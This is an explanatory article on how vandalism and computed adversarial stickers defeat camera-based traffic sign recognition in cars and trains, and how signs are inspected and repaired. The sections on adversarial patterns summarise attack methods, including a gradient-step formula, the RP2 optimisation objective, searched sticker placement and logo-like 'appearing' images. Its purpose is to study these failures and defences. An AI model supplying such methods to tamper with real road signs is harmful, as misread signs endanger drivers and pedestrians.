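# Vandalised and tampered signs: how camera-based sign recognition fails and how road and rail systems should respond

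## How a camera reads a sign, and how tampering defeats it

Traffic sign recognition (TSR) is the automatic reading of road signs from camera images. A camera behind the windscreen films the road, software finds the signs in the images and identifies what each one means, and the car shows the result to the driver or acts on it. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, found direct evidence that at least thirteen of the fifteen best-selling car brands in the United States use a windscreen camera to read signs. In Europe, under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), "intelligent speed assistance" must establish the speed limit from signs, map data or both, display it, and either warn a driver who exceeds it or hold the speed down. Railway researchers are trying the same technique on trackside signs.

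People put stickers on signs, paint over them, bend them and steal them. Researchers have also shown that a marking can make sign-recognition software fail while a human driver still reads the sign easily. How tampering affects a camera system depends on which step it disrupts, from taking the picture to acting on it.

### One sign, from first sight to action

A car approaching a stop sign at 30 mph, or about 13 metres a second, moves about 70 centimetres between frames if its camera records twenty frames a second. The sign is tiny in the early frames because its width in pixels is inversely proportional to its distance. At 40 metres it is a quarter as wide as at 10 metres and fills a sixteenth of the area.

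Each frame goes into a neural network, a program trained on many labelled images instead of written as a set of rules. The network performs detection, which is finding where a sign is in the image, and classification, which is identifying which sign it is. One-stage detectors such as YOLO are fast, while two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN are slower and usually more accurate. Both return a box around the sign and a label.

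Detectors differ widely in how early they find a sign. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, filmed a stop sign from the driving lane on sunny days and ran the video through four detectors. YOLO v2 found the clean sign in every frame within 10 metres, in 71.3% of frames between 10 and 15 metres, in 31.3% between 15 and 20, and in none beyond 20. Faster R-CNN found it in every frame out to 45 metres, the farthest distance they filmed. A car at 35 mph needs about 20 metres to brake, so YOLO v2 would leave no margin even with a clean sign. These detectors are old now, but any detector still gets fewer pixels from a distant sign.

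Sign-recognition systems rarely act on a single frame. A tracker follows the sign from frame to frame, starting a record after a set number of consecutive detections and deleting it after a set number of consecutive misses. These numbers are four and six in Baidu's Apollo driving software, and three and five in the open-source Autoware. At twenty frames a second, six misses take 0.3 seconds, in which a car at 30 mph covers 4 metres. A sticker that causes only scattered misses therefore has little effect. In the same tests, a computed sticker made YOLO v2 miss the sign in 71.2% of frames, averaged over all distances, yet in simulated drives at 25 to 35 mph the car never overran the stop line. The 71.2% also overstates the sticker's effect, because it includes long distances at which YOLO v2 missed the clean sign too. Calculated the same way, the clean sign was missed in about 66% of frames.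 When the researchers redesigned the stickers to target the stretch of road where braking has to begin, violations rose from none to around 70% of runs.

Other systems classify each frame and take a majority vote. Groß, Kläs and colleagues tested this in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023). They used German sign images in series of ten, as a car would record them on approach, and added realistic rain, darkness, haze and dirt. The classifier misread 7.89% of the images when it judged each one alone. A running majority vote cut the error rate to 5.57% on average and to 3.69% by the tenth image.

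That is a real gain, but much smaller than if each frame failed independently. Ten independent readings, each with a 7.89% chance of error, would produce a wrong majority less than once in a thousand series. In practice, errors repeat across consecutive frames because their cause, such as dirt or a sticker on the sign, is still there from one frame to the next. Some production cars also keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it, a design that Wang and colleagues call spatial memorization.

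If the car has a map, it then checks its reading of the sign against it. According to the preamble of the European Union's speed assistance rules (Official Journal of the European Union, 2021), a real sign with a number on it "should always take precedence" over other information in the vehicle. Tesla also combines cameras and maps. According to *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, an undated chapter of Tesla's Model S manual, the feature relies mainly on the cameras, and even the newest map lacks some stop signs and traffic lights.

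In the last step, the car updates its display, brakes or does nothing. The Tesla shows a red line on the instrument display where it will stop, and without that line it does not slow down. European speed assistance rules require the car to have the right limit within two seconds of passing the sign, or about 56 metres at 100 km/h. If it has no reading and shows an assumed limit instead, it must put a question mark beside the number, which gives the driver some notice that the reading is missing. The Tesla driver gets no notice of an undetected stop sign, because the display looks the same as when there is no sign.

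### Four outcomes and two ratios

*Certified control for train sign classification* (Roßbach and Leuschel, 2025) covers signs in railway shunting yards and distinguishes four outcomes. A true positive is a correct report of a sign that is there. A true negative is no report where there is no sign. A false positive is a report of a sign that is not there, or of the wrong sign. A false negative, or miss, is a failure to report a sign that is there.

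Suppose a test car drives past 100 signs and its system makes 90 reports. Of these, 81 are right, six give a real sign the wrong meaning, such as reporting an 80 as a 60, and three mistake posters or shop fronts for signs. The system doesn't report the other 13 signs. Precision is the share of reports that are right, here 81 out of 90, or 90%. Recall is the share of real signs that the system reports correctly, here 81 out of 100, or 81%. The six misread signs lower both figures, since each is a wrong report and also a real sign that the system failed to report correctly.

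Published recall figures do not always follow that definition. Roßbach and Leuschel ran three detectors on generated images containing 74,935 signs. The smallest detector made 58,003 detections, of which 40,563 were correct, and they report its recall as 0.71. These counts give 0.71 only if signs that the detector found but misread are excluded. Recall over all the signs is 0.54.

A difference between the two ratios that matters more on the road is that wrong reports are easier to catch than misses. Every report comes with a picture and a box, so a second program can recheck the box and reject a bad reading. Roßbach and Leuschel build on this with certified control, in which the AI must supply evidence that a simple checker accepts or rejects. Recall can be calculated on a test set because someone already knows where all the signs are. In traffic, a miss leaves no box to recheck, so a system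 can only notice it with information from outside the picture, such as a prior map, a stored record of which signs stand where.

### Tampering by effect and by intent

Sorted by effect, tampering produces a wrong reading, a miss or an invented sign.

In a wrong reading, the system detects a real sign but misreports its content. For example, a strip of tape or a computed pattern can alter a digit so that the system reads one speed limit as another. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported an early demonstration in real driving, in which altered speed limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car's sign reader.

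A detector misses a sign when somebody covers, removes or disguises it. Security researchers call the disguise a hiding attack, in which the sign is in full view but the detector draws no box around it. The result for the car is the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ, because a better network may detect a disguised sign but cannot detect one that has been removed.

An invented sign is one that the camera system reports when no genuine sign is there. Researchers call it an appearing attack when someone causes this deliberately. A convincing fake sign on a post fools people and cameras alike, but some patterns look like a sign only to the camera system. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to generate images that look like logos or graffiti but that recognition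 models label as stop or speed limit signs. Such an image can be put on a billboard, the back of a van or a T-shirt. The attacker never touches a real sign, so a road crew inspecting the signs would find nothing wrong.

Damage to signs can be sorted by intent. Ordinary damage is not aimed at machines, while an adversarial pattern is a marking computed to make a recognition model fail while people can still read the sign. Some cases are hard to classify. Someone who turns a 3 into an 8 with black tape may want to fool drivers or cameras, or may do it for fun, and no computation is involved. The distinction is still useful because ordinary damage is common and haphazard, while an adversarial pattern is rare and can be copied. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), a paper on attack patches along the edges of signs, lists efficacy, repeatability, low cost and stealthiness as the measures of a good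 attack. A band sticker meets the low-cost measure at most.

Regulators have mostly focused on clean signs. The European Commission applies its two-second requirement at least to signs without significant damage, and it counts fading, bending and vandalism as damage. A car can be approved without being tested on a vandalised sign.

### Why a network fails on a sign that people can read

A driver recognises a stop sign by its eight sides, its red colour and the word on it, and ignores a sticker. The network is not taught to do this. Instead, training adjusts millions of internal numbers until the network gives the right labels for the training images, and it can use any pattern in the pixels that helps, whether or not a person would notice it. Ma and colleagues attribute the weakness to this difference between the features that models learn and those that human vision uses. A marking can disrupt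 the features the network uses without affecting the ones a driver relies on.

An attacker can calculate which marking does so. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, set out the basic method. Treat the image as a long list of pixel values x, and let g(x) be a measure of how wrong the network's answer is. The gradient ∇g(x) gives, for every pixel, the direction in which a small change makes the answer worse. If the attacker may change each value by at most a small amount ε, the best single step is

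x′ = x + ε · sign(∇g(x)),

that is, every pixel moves by ε in its own harmful direction. To a first approximation g then rises by ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. A colour image of 200 by 200 pixels has 120,000 values, so changes too faint to see can add up to a different answer, because all of them push the same way. Random dirt of the same strength would mostly cancel out. An untargeted attack settles for any wrong answer, while a targeted one steers the network to a particular label, such as a higher speed limit.

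Attackers on a real road cannot control every pixel that the camera records, so they print a patch or a whole poster, accept that people will see it, and alter that area strongly. They average the calculation over many simulated distances and angles so that the pattern keeps working as the car approaches. They seldom have access to the network in the car, so they compute the pattern on a similar one and hope that it also works on the car's. Ordinary damage causes failures without any such calculation. Groß and colleagues sort the causes of error into limits of the model (such as too few training examples), poor input (such as rain or a steamed-up lens), and use in conditions the system was not built for. Graffiti can fall under any of these.

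### Which error is dangerous, and who is there to catch it

Precision and recall weight all signs equally, but some recognition errors are more dangerous than others. In the German shunting yards that Roßbach and Leuschel study, the signs for "stop" and "track free" show the same two half-circles at different angles. Missing a "stop" sign can cause a collision, and so can falsely reporting "track free", because the locomotive may then ignore a stop signal, whereas falsely reporting "stop" causes a delay.

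On the road, Wang and colleagues tested the stop sign and the 25 mph sign because a missed stop sign can lead to a crash at a junction, and 25 mph usually marks a residential street or a school. A false stop is usually the less harmful mistake here too, but a car may have others close behind it, unlike a locomotive in a yard. Braking when in doubt is therefore a sound rule at walking pace but a doubtful one at 120 km/h. Ma and colleagues give the example of a false 5 km/h limit on a motorway, which could trigger sudden braking and a rear-end collision, and Tesla warns owners that stopping at a green light may confuse other drivers and cause a crash.

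How much a misread sign matters depends on whether a person is watching. Cars are usually rated from Level 0 to Level 5 on the scale in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The scale excludes devices that only inform or warn the driver, so a plain speed limit display does not count as automation. At Level 2 the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must supervise throughout and be ready to take over with or without warning, as the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *levels of automation* explains. From Level 3 up, the system does all the driving while it is engaged. According to CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021), a Level 3 car that cannot continue hands control back and gives the driver some time to get ready, whereas a Level 4 car never relies on a driver to take over.

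A Level 3 system can hand over to the driver when it knows it cannot read a sign, but it has no reason to do so if it never detected the sign. At Level 2, an attentive driver can still see the sign and catch the miss, but at Level 4 no one is responsible for looking.

The highest Grade of Automation for railways, GoA4, is fully automatic operation. Automated train functions must perform better than a human driver, and each has a maximum error rate, called the tolerable hazard rate. According to Roßbach and Leuschel, AI models for train perception are typically not accurate enough to meet this limit.

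## Ordinary stickers, graffiti and damage, and the upkeep of signs

How often a car meets a damaged sign depends on where it drives, and the published figures depend as much on the counting method. The most detailed count, *Plan Recommendation for Traffic Sign Management* (Heaslip, Boggs and colleagues, 2012), covers 1,716 state-run signs in Utah, examined by hand. It found major damage, meaning a substantial loss of legibility, on 28% of them. Vandalism was the main damage on 160 signs (9.3%), cracking on 148, bending on 48, peeling on 40, and other problems, such as fading, on 91. Vandalism, which included bullet holes, paintballs, eggs, stickers and spray paint, affected 17.8% of signs on canyon roads and 4.6% in towns. The vandalism figures are probably low, because the team recorded only one kind of damage per sign and classed bullet holes that had spread into cracks as cracking.

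In 2012 a vehicle with cameras and a laser scanner also drove past more than 97,000 of Utah's signs at freeway speed. Khalilikhah and Heaslip (2017), in *Prediction of Traffic Sign Vandalism That Obstructs Critical Messages to Drivers*, report that an operator checking the daytime pictures noted damage on almost 7% of the signs and vandalism on about 1,500, or 1.5%. The hand survey in the same state found four times the rate of damage and six times the rate of vandalism. It included more rural signs, which vandals hit more often, but this doesn't explain the gap, because in towns alone the hand survey found vandalism on 4.6% of signs and the drive-by pictures showed it on 0.9%. A picture from a passing vehicle probably shows less than a person sees from the foot of the post. Damage that an operator can't see in a picture may not affect a car's sign recognition either, though that is far from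 certain, since networks and people rely on different features.

Vandals hit some kinds of sign more than others. In the drive-by survey, they had vandalised 3.7% of yellow signs, which are mostly warnings, and 0.7% of green ones. Bend warnings made up 30% of the vandalised signs, speed signs nearly 11%, and stop and yield signs together about 2%. Height seems to protect signs, as 2.5% of those mounted five to seven feet above the road showed vandalism, compared with 0.12% of those above ten feet.

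Both surveys could count only signs that were still there. According to Iowa State University (2019), which cites a study by the state's transport department, the most common form of vandalism is breaking or knocking down signs, followed by stealing them. Only about 11% of vandalised signs have been shot. The Fiji Roads Authority gets reports of missing signs every day, according to FBC News' *Vandalism and reckless driving blamed for damages* (2026). A survey of damaged sign faces therefore misses a large share of the problem.

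Cost estimates are also uncertain, and two published by Iowa State University differ by a factor of about eight. *How Many Bullet Holes Does It Take to Kill a Sign?* (2019) puts the annual cost to American taxpayers at about $414 million, and reports that vandals hit one Iowa sign in ten each year. Another page from the university, citing the US Department of Transportation, puts repairs and replacements at more than $50 million a year.

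### The Welsh 20 mph signs

Sign damage can rise suddenly. On 17 September 2023 Wales lowered the speed limit in most residential areas from 30 to 20 mph, and more than 469,000 people signed a petition against the change. *Increase in vandalism towards speed limit signs* (Owen and Thomas, 2024) uses council figures to show that five council areas in south-east Wales then recorded at least 145 incidents of damage to speed limit signs in about six months, against 101 in the previous five years. The rate rose from fewer than two incidents a month to about 24. Police in the area had recorded two incidents. Part of the rise may come from councils watching their new signs more closely, and the total is incomplete because Newport could not say how many incidents it had.

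The repairs were cheap, costing Caerphilly £4,525 and Blaenau Gwent £66. For a camera, the position of the paint matters more, and the vandals often sprayed black over the figure 20. *Vandals attack more than 150 20mph speed limit signs in Wales* (Corfield, 2024) reports the same from Carmarthenshire, where somebody also snapped a sign in half. Wrexham Council's *Damaging or removing 20mph signs could cost you* (2023) reports that some of the vandalised or stolen signs were on the approaches to schools.

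### What an ordinary sticker does to a classifier

Most research on stickered signs concerns computed patterns. In *Traffic Sign Classifiers Under Physical World Realistic Sticker Occlusions* (2022), Bayzidi, Smajic and colleagues at Volkswagen and the Technical University of Munich thought that this left out the more common case, a sticker that somebody puts on a sign with no thought of cars. They also doubted that computed patterns would still work at a distance, at speed or in bad light, since earlier tests had used very small networks or a camera close to the sign. They therefore studied everyday stickers separately, both when placed at random and when deliberately placed where they would most disrupt recognition.

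The researchers trained eleven image classifiers, all standard designs of the time with up to 152 layers, on about 50,000 German sign images in 43 classes. The five target signs were 30 km/h, yield, stop, no entry and children crossing. A crisp sticker pasted into a dim, blurred photograph would give the network an artificial clue, so they matched each sticker to the photograph's brightness and contrast, then added the sideways blur caused by a moving camera. They measured the severity of each attack by the share of the sign's area that stickers covered.

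The stickers went on in three ways:

- Random placement, repeated 100 times for each experiment.
- Placement by saliency. The researchers calculated the gradient m = ∂y′/∂x of the network's score y′ for its chosen class at each pixel x, and put the stickers where m was largest.
- Placement by search. They tried every sticker in their pool at 100 random positions, measured the network's average error over all the images, and kept the sticker and position that raised it most. Then they repeated the search for the next sticker with the first one still in place.

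Up to five randomly placed stickers, covering up to 20% of the sign, caused no significant drop in accuracy. Stickers in positions chosen by a search reduced accuracy far more on every class. On the children crossing sign, two or three stickers over the figures in the middle brought accuracy close to zero. Of the five classes, the 30 km/h sign was the most sensitive and the stop sign the least.

The eleven networks differed in accuracy but shared weak spots. When Bayzidi and colleagues optimised the stickers against the same network they then tested, accuracy over the five signs fell to 8.6% for ResNet18, one of the shallower designs, and to 38.6% for VGG19. Stickers optimised against ResNet18 alone cut the average accuracy of all eleven networks to 30.3%. An attacker would therefore not need the car's own network to find a good position for a sticker.

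For a field test, they put the stickers on real signs and filmed them with a phone on the dashboard while driving towards them from 50 metres away. They compared the searched stickers with two kinds of computed sticker from earlier research, one of which is also placed in a chosen position. The test did not include random stickers. The table gives the percentage of video frames that the classifiers read correctly, averaged over three networks for the children crossing sign and two for each of the others.

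| Sign | Clean sign | Ordinary stickers, searched positions | Computed stickers, chosen positions | Computed patch, any position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 97.9 | 0.7 | 29.2 | 100 |
| Yield | 100 | 2.6 | 67.1 | 99.4 |
| Stop | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| No entry | 99.6 | 5.2 | 72.0 | 100 |
| Children crossing | 100 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 99.4 |
| Average share of sign covered | 0 | 18.1 | 19.9 | 24.0 |

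The patch that covered the most area did the least harm to recognition. Bayzidi and colleagues concluded that the computed stickers that did work had succeeded by covering important parts of the sign, and that their eye-catching pattern had contributed little.

The study tested its networks only on signs that had already been located, so it could not show whether a stickered sign goes undetected. It also did not test fluorescent stickers. Its result for random stickers is an average over 100 trials, which can hide rare harmful placements. Such placements do exist among random ones, because the study's search picked its positions from random tries. A band sticker on the 3 of a 30 sign does real harm, but a randomly placed one seldom lands there.

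### Where a sign keeps its identity

A classifier has to distinguish similar signs by the parts that differ between them. The German 20, 30 and 80 signs are all white discs with a red rim and a final zero, so only the first digit, which fills a small part of the disc, separates them. A sticker over that digit removes nearly all the information that distinguishes a 30 from an 80, while a sticker three times as large across the rim and the zero removes almost none. The children crossing sign likewise shares its red triangle with other warnings and differs only in the picture at its centre.

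A stop sign is much harder to make unrecognisable. It is the only octagon among the 43 German classes, and its word appears on none of the others. If a sticker hides two letters, the remaining letters and the outline are still enough to identify the sign. Bayzidi and colleagues saw that the sticker positions found by search for the stop sign were not concentrated on any one feature.

They suggest checking that a system reporting 30 km/h can locate a visible 3 in the picture, since the 3 was crucial to every network. This would catch some false 30 km/h readings, but it would not help recognise a 30 whose 3 is covered by a sticker.

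A much smaller experiment with leaves gave similar results for American signs. Etim (2024), in *Fall Leaf Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification*, digitally placed a maple, oak or poplar leaf over photographs of five signs. A program tried leaves covering between a tenth and half of the sign, in eight rotations and at positions all over the face. It kept the combination that produced a wrong answer with the highest confidence, which is the score, up to 100%, that a classifier gives its answer. The network misclassified the sign in ten of the fifteen pairings of sign and leaf. With each of the three leaves, it classified the merge sign as a pedestrian crossing with about 97% confidence. Only the maple leaf caused an error on the stop sign, and none did on the yield sign.

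Etim searched for the worst position and did not measure how often a falling leaf sticks there, so the ten successes do not show that autumn leaves cause two signs in three to be misread. The network had four layers and could recognise 16 signs, and the test used a single picture of each target. The yield sign's resistance may also be due to the network or the photograph, since a yield sign with ordinary stickers was read in 2.6% of frames in the Munich field test.

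A follow-up on the same small network shows that a larger sticker is not always worse. In *Adversarial Universal Stickers*, Etim and Szefer (2025) put plain rectangles at the same position on three Street View signs. The network's confidence in its wrong answers grew with the size of a black rectangle, but with a white one it peaked at a size of 25% by 35% of the sign's dimensions and then fell.

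The Welsh graffiti differs from random stickers in where it lands on the sign. People who are angry about a speed limit paint over the number because that is the part people read. The classifier also depends on the number, so even ordinary damage does the most harm there, however small the mark. The reassuring result from Munich therefore applies much better to band stickers and adverts than to protest graffiti.

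### Testing on signs with real damage

The Munich stickers and the leaves were mostly added digitally to pictures of clean signs. Researchers have since started collecting pictures of signs with real damage or obstructions, but these collections also have problems.

*Training A Neural Network For Partially Occluded Road Sign Identification* (2025) uses 5,746 street photographs that volunteers took of 26 kinds of sign, some fully visible and some partly covered. The photographs are very unevenly spread, with 892 uncovered examples of one kind of sign and only one of another, so for the rarest signs there is hardly any baseline for measuring the effect of the covering.

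*Synset Signset Germany* (2025) generates its signs instead. Random processes fade the colours and add grey dirt and rectangles, and a network trained on more than 200 worn signs turns the result into a realistic sign surface. The rectangles represent old stickers, which were common on the real signs. This method can produce any number of pictures at any level of damage. But randomly placed rectangles hardly affected the Munich classifiers, so a good score on such pictures would be weak evidence that a classifier can read a sign with paint across its number.

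Attackers can also use pictures of real damage to design an attack. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) uses 2,272 pictures of damaged signs and 2,257 of undamaged ones to train a program that can make any clean sign look worn. A second step searches for a kind of wear that makes the classifier misread the sign, and a road worker could hardly tell the result from an ordinary old sign.

Researchers would need a sample that includes damaged signs in the same proportions as on the road to measure how often damage misleads cars in daily traffic. Web searches and volunteers looking for covered signs do not provide such a sample. The Utah surveys do, but their purpose was maintenance, and the surveyors did not run sign-recognition software on the pictures.

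### Inspection, cleaning and replacement

The owner of a sign, usually a state or a council, has to find damage before it can repair it. The state inspects a third of the signs in one Wyoming district each year, according to Cowboy State Daily's *People Steal Wyoming's Road Signs Because They Think They're "Cool"* (2024), so unreported damage can last up to three years. Of 476 signs due for replacement there in the following year, 368 were peeling, faded or at the end of their useful lives.

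Many inspections check how well signs reflect light rather than whether drivers can read them. American rules set a minimum for retroreflectivity, the ability of a sign's surface to send headlight beams back towards the driver. In Utah, 150 of the 160 vandalised signs met this minimum, because paint across part of the face leaves the rest as bright as before, but about half of the cracked signs failed. Heaslip and colleagues therefore recommended that the state manage legibility as carefully as brightness. They estimated that a crew judging signs by eye from a moving car at night, after looking at sample signs of the minimum brightness, would need 1,835 hours to inspect all 95,000 of Utah's signs. That is 229 nights at eight hours a night, and they advised against inspecting outside the summer months.

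Cleaning can make a damaged sign worse. Heaslip and colleagues found a stop sign that had become harder to read because its red surface film had been removed along with the graffiti, and another sign whose reflective layer had been damaged by a sticker remover. The red colour is one of the features that make camera recognition of stop signs so robust. Manufacturers recommend mild soap and a soft cloth, and advise against high-pressure spray. They also sell clear protective films that allow graffiti to be removed without harming the layer below, but the film must be applied before the graffiti. Heaslip and colleagues expected most attempts to restore Utah's existing signs to fail, and they recommended film for replacement signs in places with a lot of graffiti. Film does not protect signs from being bent or stolen.

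Repair times are harder to find than damage counts, but they can be roughly estimated. If signs are repaired as fast as they are damaged, the share damaged at any moment equals the share damaged each year multiplied by the average wait for repair in years. With Iowa's rate of one sign in ten per year, the 1.5% in Utah's drive-by pictures would mean a wait of about eight weeks, and the 9.3% in the hand survey about eleven months. This estimate combines data from two states. Iowa's figure also includes stolen and flattened signs, which the Utah surveys mostly could not detect, so the real wait for a sign that still stands is probably longer.

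Limited money and attention delay repairs further. In Donegal, Ireland, people have been painting over English place names for some years. Highland Radio's *DCC urges people to stop defacing road signs* (2026) reports that the council will begin a cleaning programme this year and has warned its members that the repairs will take money from other work. Stuff's *Damaged or missing road signs cost Southland council $125,000 in 10 months* (2024) reports that the council in New Zealand's Southland district spent $125,380 on damaged or missing signs in ten months of 2023, and in many cases could not tell vandalism from accident.

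Software could speed up the search for damaged signs. *Rethinking Infrastructure Inspection as Image Difference Classification* (2026) uses 970 pairs of photographs from National Highways, which runs England's main roads. Each pair shows a sign in good condition and again at a later inspection, and the task is to name what has changed, such as a tilted post or a dirty face. The comparison helps because a shape already in the first photograph cannot be new damage. The set contains 184 loose or detached sign faces but only 20 vandalised ones, so one mistake changes the vandalism score by five percentage points. *A VLM-Enhanced Framework for Comprehensive Traffic Sign Condition Assessment* (2026), which applies a model that handles both pictures and text, had the same shortage, so 300 of its 706 pictures of damaged signs are clean signs with simulated damage such as cracks, fading and graffiti.

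### Cars that report damaged signs

Cars with cameras pass most signs far more often than any inspector does. A European patent, granted in May 2026 to Pohl, Tanriover and colleagues (2026), in *Vehicle-Based Measurement of Signal Object Integrity*, describes how they could report damage:

1. The car looks up in its map where a sign should stand.
2. It takes the camera picture of that place and cuts out the region where the sign should appear.
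3. A classifier examines the cut-out and returns a type of sign with a confidence score. A score below a set threshold counts as a hint of damage.
4. A second classifier examines the same cut-out and names the kind of damage, such as something covering the sign, a bent shape, worn or absent markings, or added markings. It can also grade how bad the damage is.
5. The car transmits the result, if need be with a compressed picture, and the road authority can rank its repairs by the reports of many cars over time.

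Checking one car's reports against another's can reduce false alarms, as an example with invented error rates shows. Suppose 15 of 1,000 signs are vandalised, the share in Utah's drive-by survey, and a car flags 90% of them. Suppose it also wrongly flags 5% of the good signs because of rain, glare or a dirty lens. It then sends about 63 reports, of which 13 or 14, roughly one in five, are right. If the authority acts only when two cars flag the same sign, and the cars' mistakes are independent, about 15 signs remain, and five out of six of them are vandalised. A second car will repeat mistakes that have a permanent cause, such as deep shade or an unusual design.

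The threshold catches signs the classifier is unsure about, so it works worst on damage that makes the classifier mistake one sign for another. Adding more cars does not fix this. The classifier misread the merge sign with a leaf on it at 97% confidence. Such a sign would pass as undamaged unless the map also recorded which sign stands there, so that the car could notice the mismatch.

Neither classifier can assess a removed sign, because the image patch that the car cuts out shows only hedge or sky. A low score on that patch could mean that somebody stole the sign, that a lorry blocked the view, or that the car's estimated position was off by a few metres. To deal with this, the system in the patent's description compares the map with what the cars observe and reports any discrepancy, including a missing sign. Repeated passes can rule out a lorry, but they cannot distinguish a theft from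 an outdated map entry for a sign that the council deliberately removed. If the map never listed the sign, the cars will not check for it.

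## Stickers designed to fool the recogniser

Everyday stickers mislead a classifier mainly when they hide the part of the sign that distinguishes it from other signs. An attacker can produce a chosen wrong answer more reliably by having a computer design the marking. In the best-known case, software read a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) described their method, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, and presented the final version of the paper at a computer vision conference in 2018.

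### One marking for many distances and angles

Most earlier attacks altered a stored image pixel by pixel. At the roadside that is much harder, because a camera may not register a very faint change, printers reproduce colours imprecisely, and the picture changes with every metre the car travels. RP2 searches for a single marking δ that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + E[ J( f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y* ) ]

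- The last term does the attacking. Here xᵢ is one picture from a large collection of pictures of the sign, f is the classifier, and y* is the wrong answer that the attacker wants. J measures how far the classifier's answer is from y*, and E averages this over the whole collection.
- Tᵢ turns and scales the marking in the same way as the sign in picture i, because a sticker turns with the sign it is on.
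- M, the mask, is a grid of zeros and ones the size of the classifier's input. Multiplying by it wipes out any change outside the chosen area.
- NPS, the non-printability score, grows when the marking contains colours that a printer can't reproduce.
- ‖M·δ‖ is the size of the change, and λ sets how heavily it counts. A larger λ gives a fainter marking.

Averaging over the collection makes the marking work on the road. Eykholt and colleagues filled the collection with real photographs taken at different distances and angles and in different light, because simulated changes can miss physical effects. They also added copies that a program had cropped, brightened or distorted. A marking that works only from straight ahead gets a poor average score, so the search selects one that works fairly well from everywhere. Such a marking also gets past a majority vote over frames.

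The mask confines the marking to the surface of the sign. Eykholt and colleagues also shaped it to resemble graffiti, which people are used to ignoring. The mask's position affected how well the attack worked, and they supposed that a sign has strong and weak features for classification. The Munich experiments with ordinary stickers are consistent with this.

### What the classifiers read

Eykholt and colleagues trained two classifiers. LISA-CNN, trained on the LISA collection of American sign pictures, distinguished 17 kinds of sign and classified 91% of its test pictures correctly. GTSRB-CNN, trained on German signs, classified 95.7% correctly. The team had no German stop sign to experiment on, so they replaced the pictures of German stop signs in GTSRB-CNN's training set with pictures of American ones.

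In the stationary test, the researchers photographed each sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away (1.5 to 12 metres) and up to 60 degrees to the side. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier gave the specific wrong answer they wanted and had read the clean sign correctly from the same position. In the drive-by test, they fixed a phone to a car, started filming about 250 feet (76 metres) from the sign, drove towards it at up to 20 mph and classified every tenth frame.

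| Marking | Classifier | Intended misreading | Stationary test | Drive-by test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster of a stop sign, subtly altered | LISA-CNN | 45 mph | 100% | 100% |
| Printed poster of a right-turn warning, arrow altered | LISA-CNN | Stop | 73.3% | not reported |
| Graffiti-like stickers on a real stop sign | LISA-CNN | 45 mph | 66.7% | not reported |
| Black and white stickers like abstract art on a real stop sign | LISA-CNN | 45 mph | 100% | 84.8% |
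| The same type of sticker on a real stop sign | GTSRB-CNN | Speed limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |

The attacks' failures matter less than a reader might infer from the percentages. All five failures of the graffiti-like stickers happened within 10 feet of the sign, by which point a moving car should already have braked. From 15 feet or farther, LISA-CNN read 45 mph every time. From four positions it did not give the intended answer for the right-turn sign, but it still misread the sign, three times as an added lane and once as a yield sign.

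Press accounts don't always match these results. IEEE Spectrum's *Slight Street Sign Modifications Can Completely Fool Machine Learning Algorithms* (2017) covered the first version of the paper and reported that a little spray paint or some stickers fooled a classifier "100 percent of the time". It gave 73.33% for the graffiti-like stickers, where the final paper has 66.67%. Three years later, CBS News' *Tesla tricked into speeding by researchers using electrical tape* and MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* both wrote that the stickers had fooled a self-driving car. The study used no self-driving car, only a vehicle carrying a phone in the drive-by test, and the classifiers processed the video separately from any driving.

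### Small networks and hand-cropped pictures

The experiment also left out a step that a real car has to perform, because Eykholt and colleagues cropped every picture by hand so that the sign filled the frame as it had in the pictures used to compute the marking. When they retested the abstract stickers with less careful crops, the share of intended misreadings fell from 100% to 70% for LISA-CNN and from 80% to 60% for GTSRB-CNN. Poor cropping therefore gave the attacker less control over the answer, but LISA-CNN still misread the stop sign in 90% of pictures and GTSRB-CNN in all of them.

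A car has to find a sign in the camera image before it can crop it. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a 2019 review, reports that self-driving cars more commonly use detectors than classifiers, and that several studies had found that such signs were not yet a danger to detectors. But Eykholt and colleagues later reported that an improved version of their RP2 attack succeeded against the detector YOLO.

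They also had full access to the networks they attacked. They left open whether the method would work without it, but argued that an attacker could reconstruct a car's network closely enough by probing it. *MobilBye* (2019), a study that spoofed signs to mislead a commercial driver-assistance system, objects that the sticker studies attacked only models the researchers had trained themselves. Wang and colleagues have since tested published sticker attacks on production cars.

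LISA-CNN is also a very small network, with three convolutional layers (layers that scan a picture for local patterns) followed by one that makes the decision. The Munich study mostly used much deeper networks, and its field test produced no misread stop signs, even with computed stickers. The two studies differ in too many ways to compare directly, but some of RP2's success may have come from the networks it was tested on.

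### The standard models against ordinary ones

Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024) examined that question in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*. They had noticed that even recent attack papers still used LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, each usually with the dataset it was designed for. They trained these two designs and a third common one on both the American and the German signs. They added five general-purpose image classifiers, including ResNet18 and MobileNetV2.

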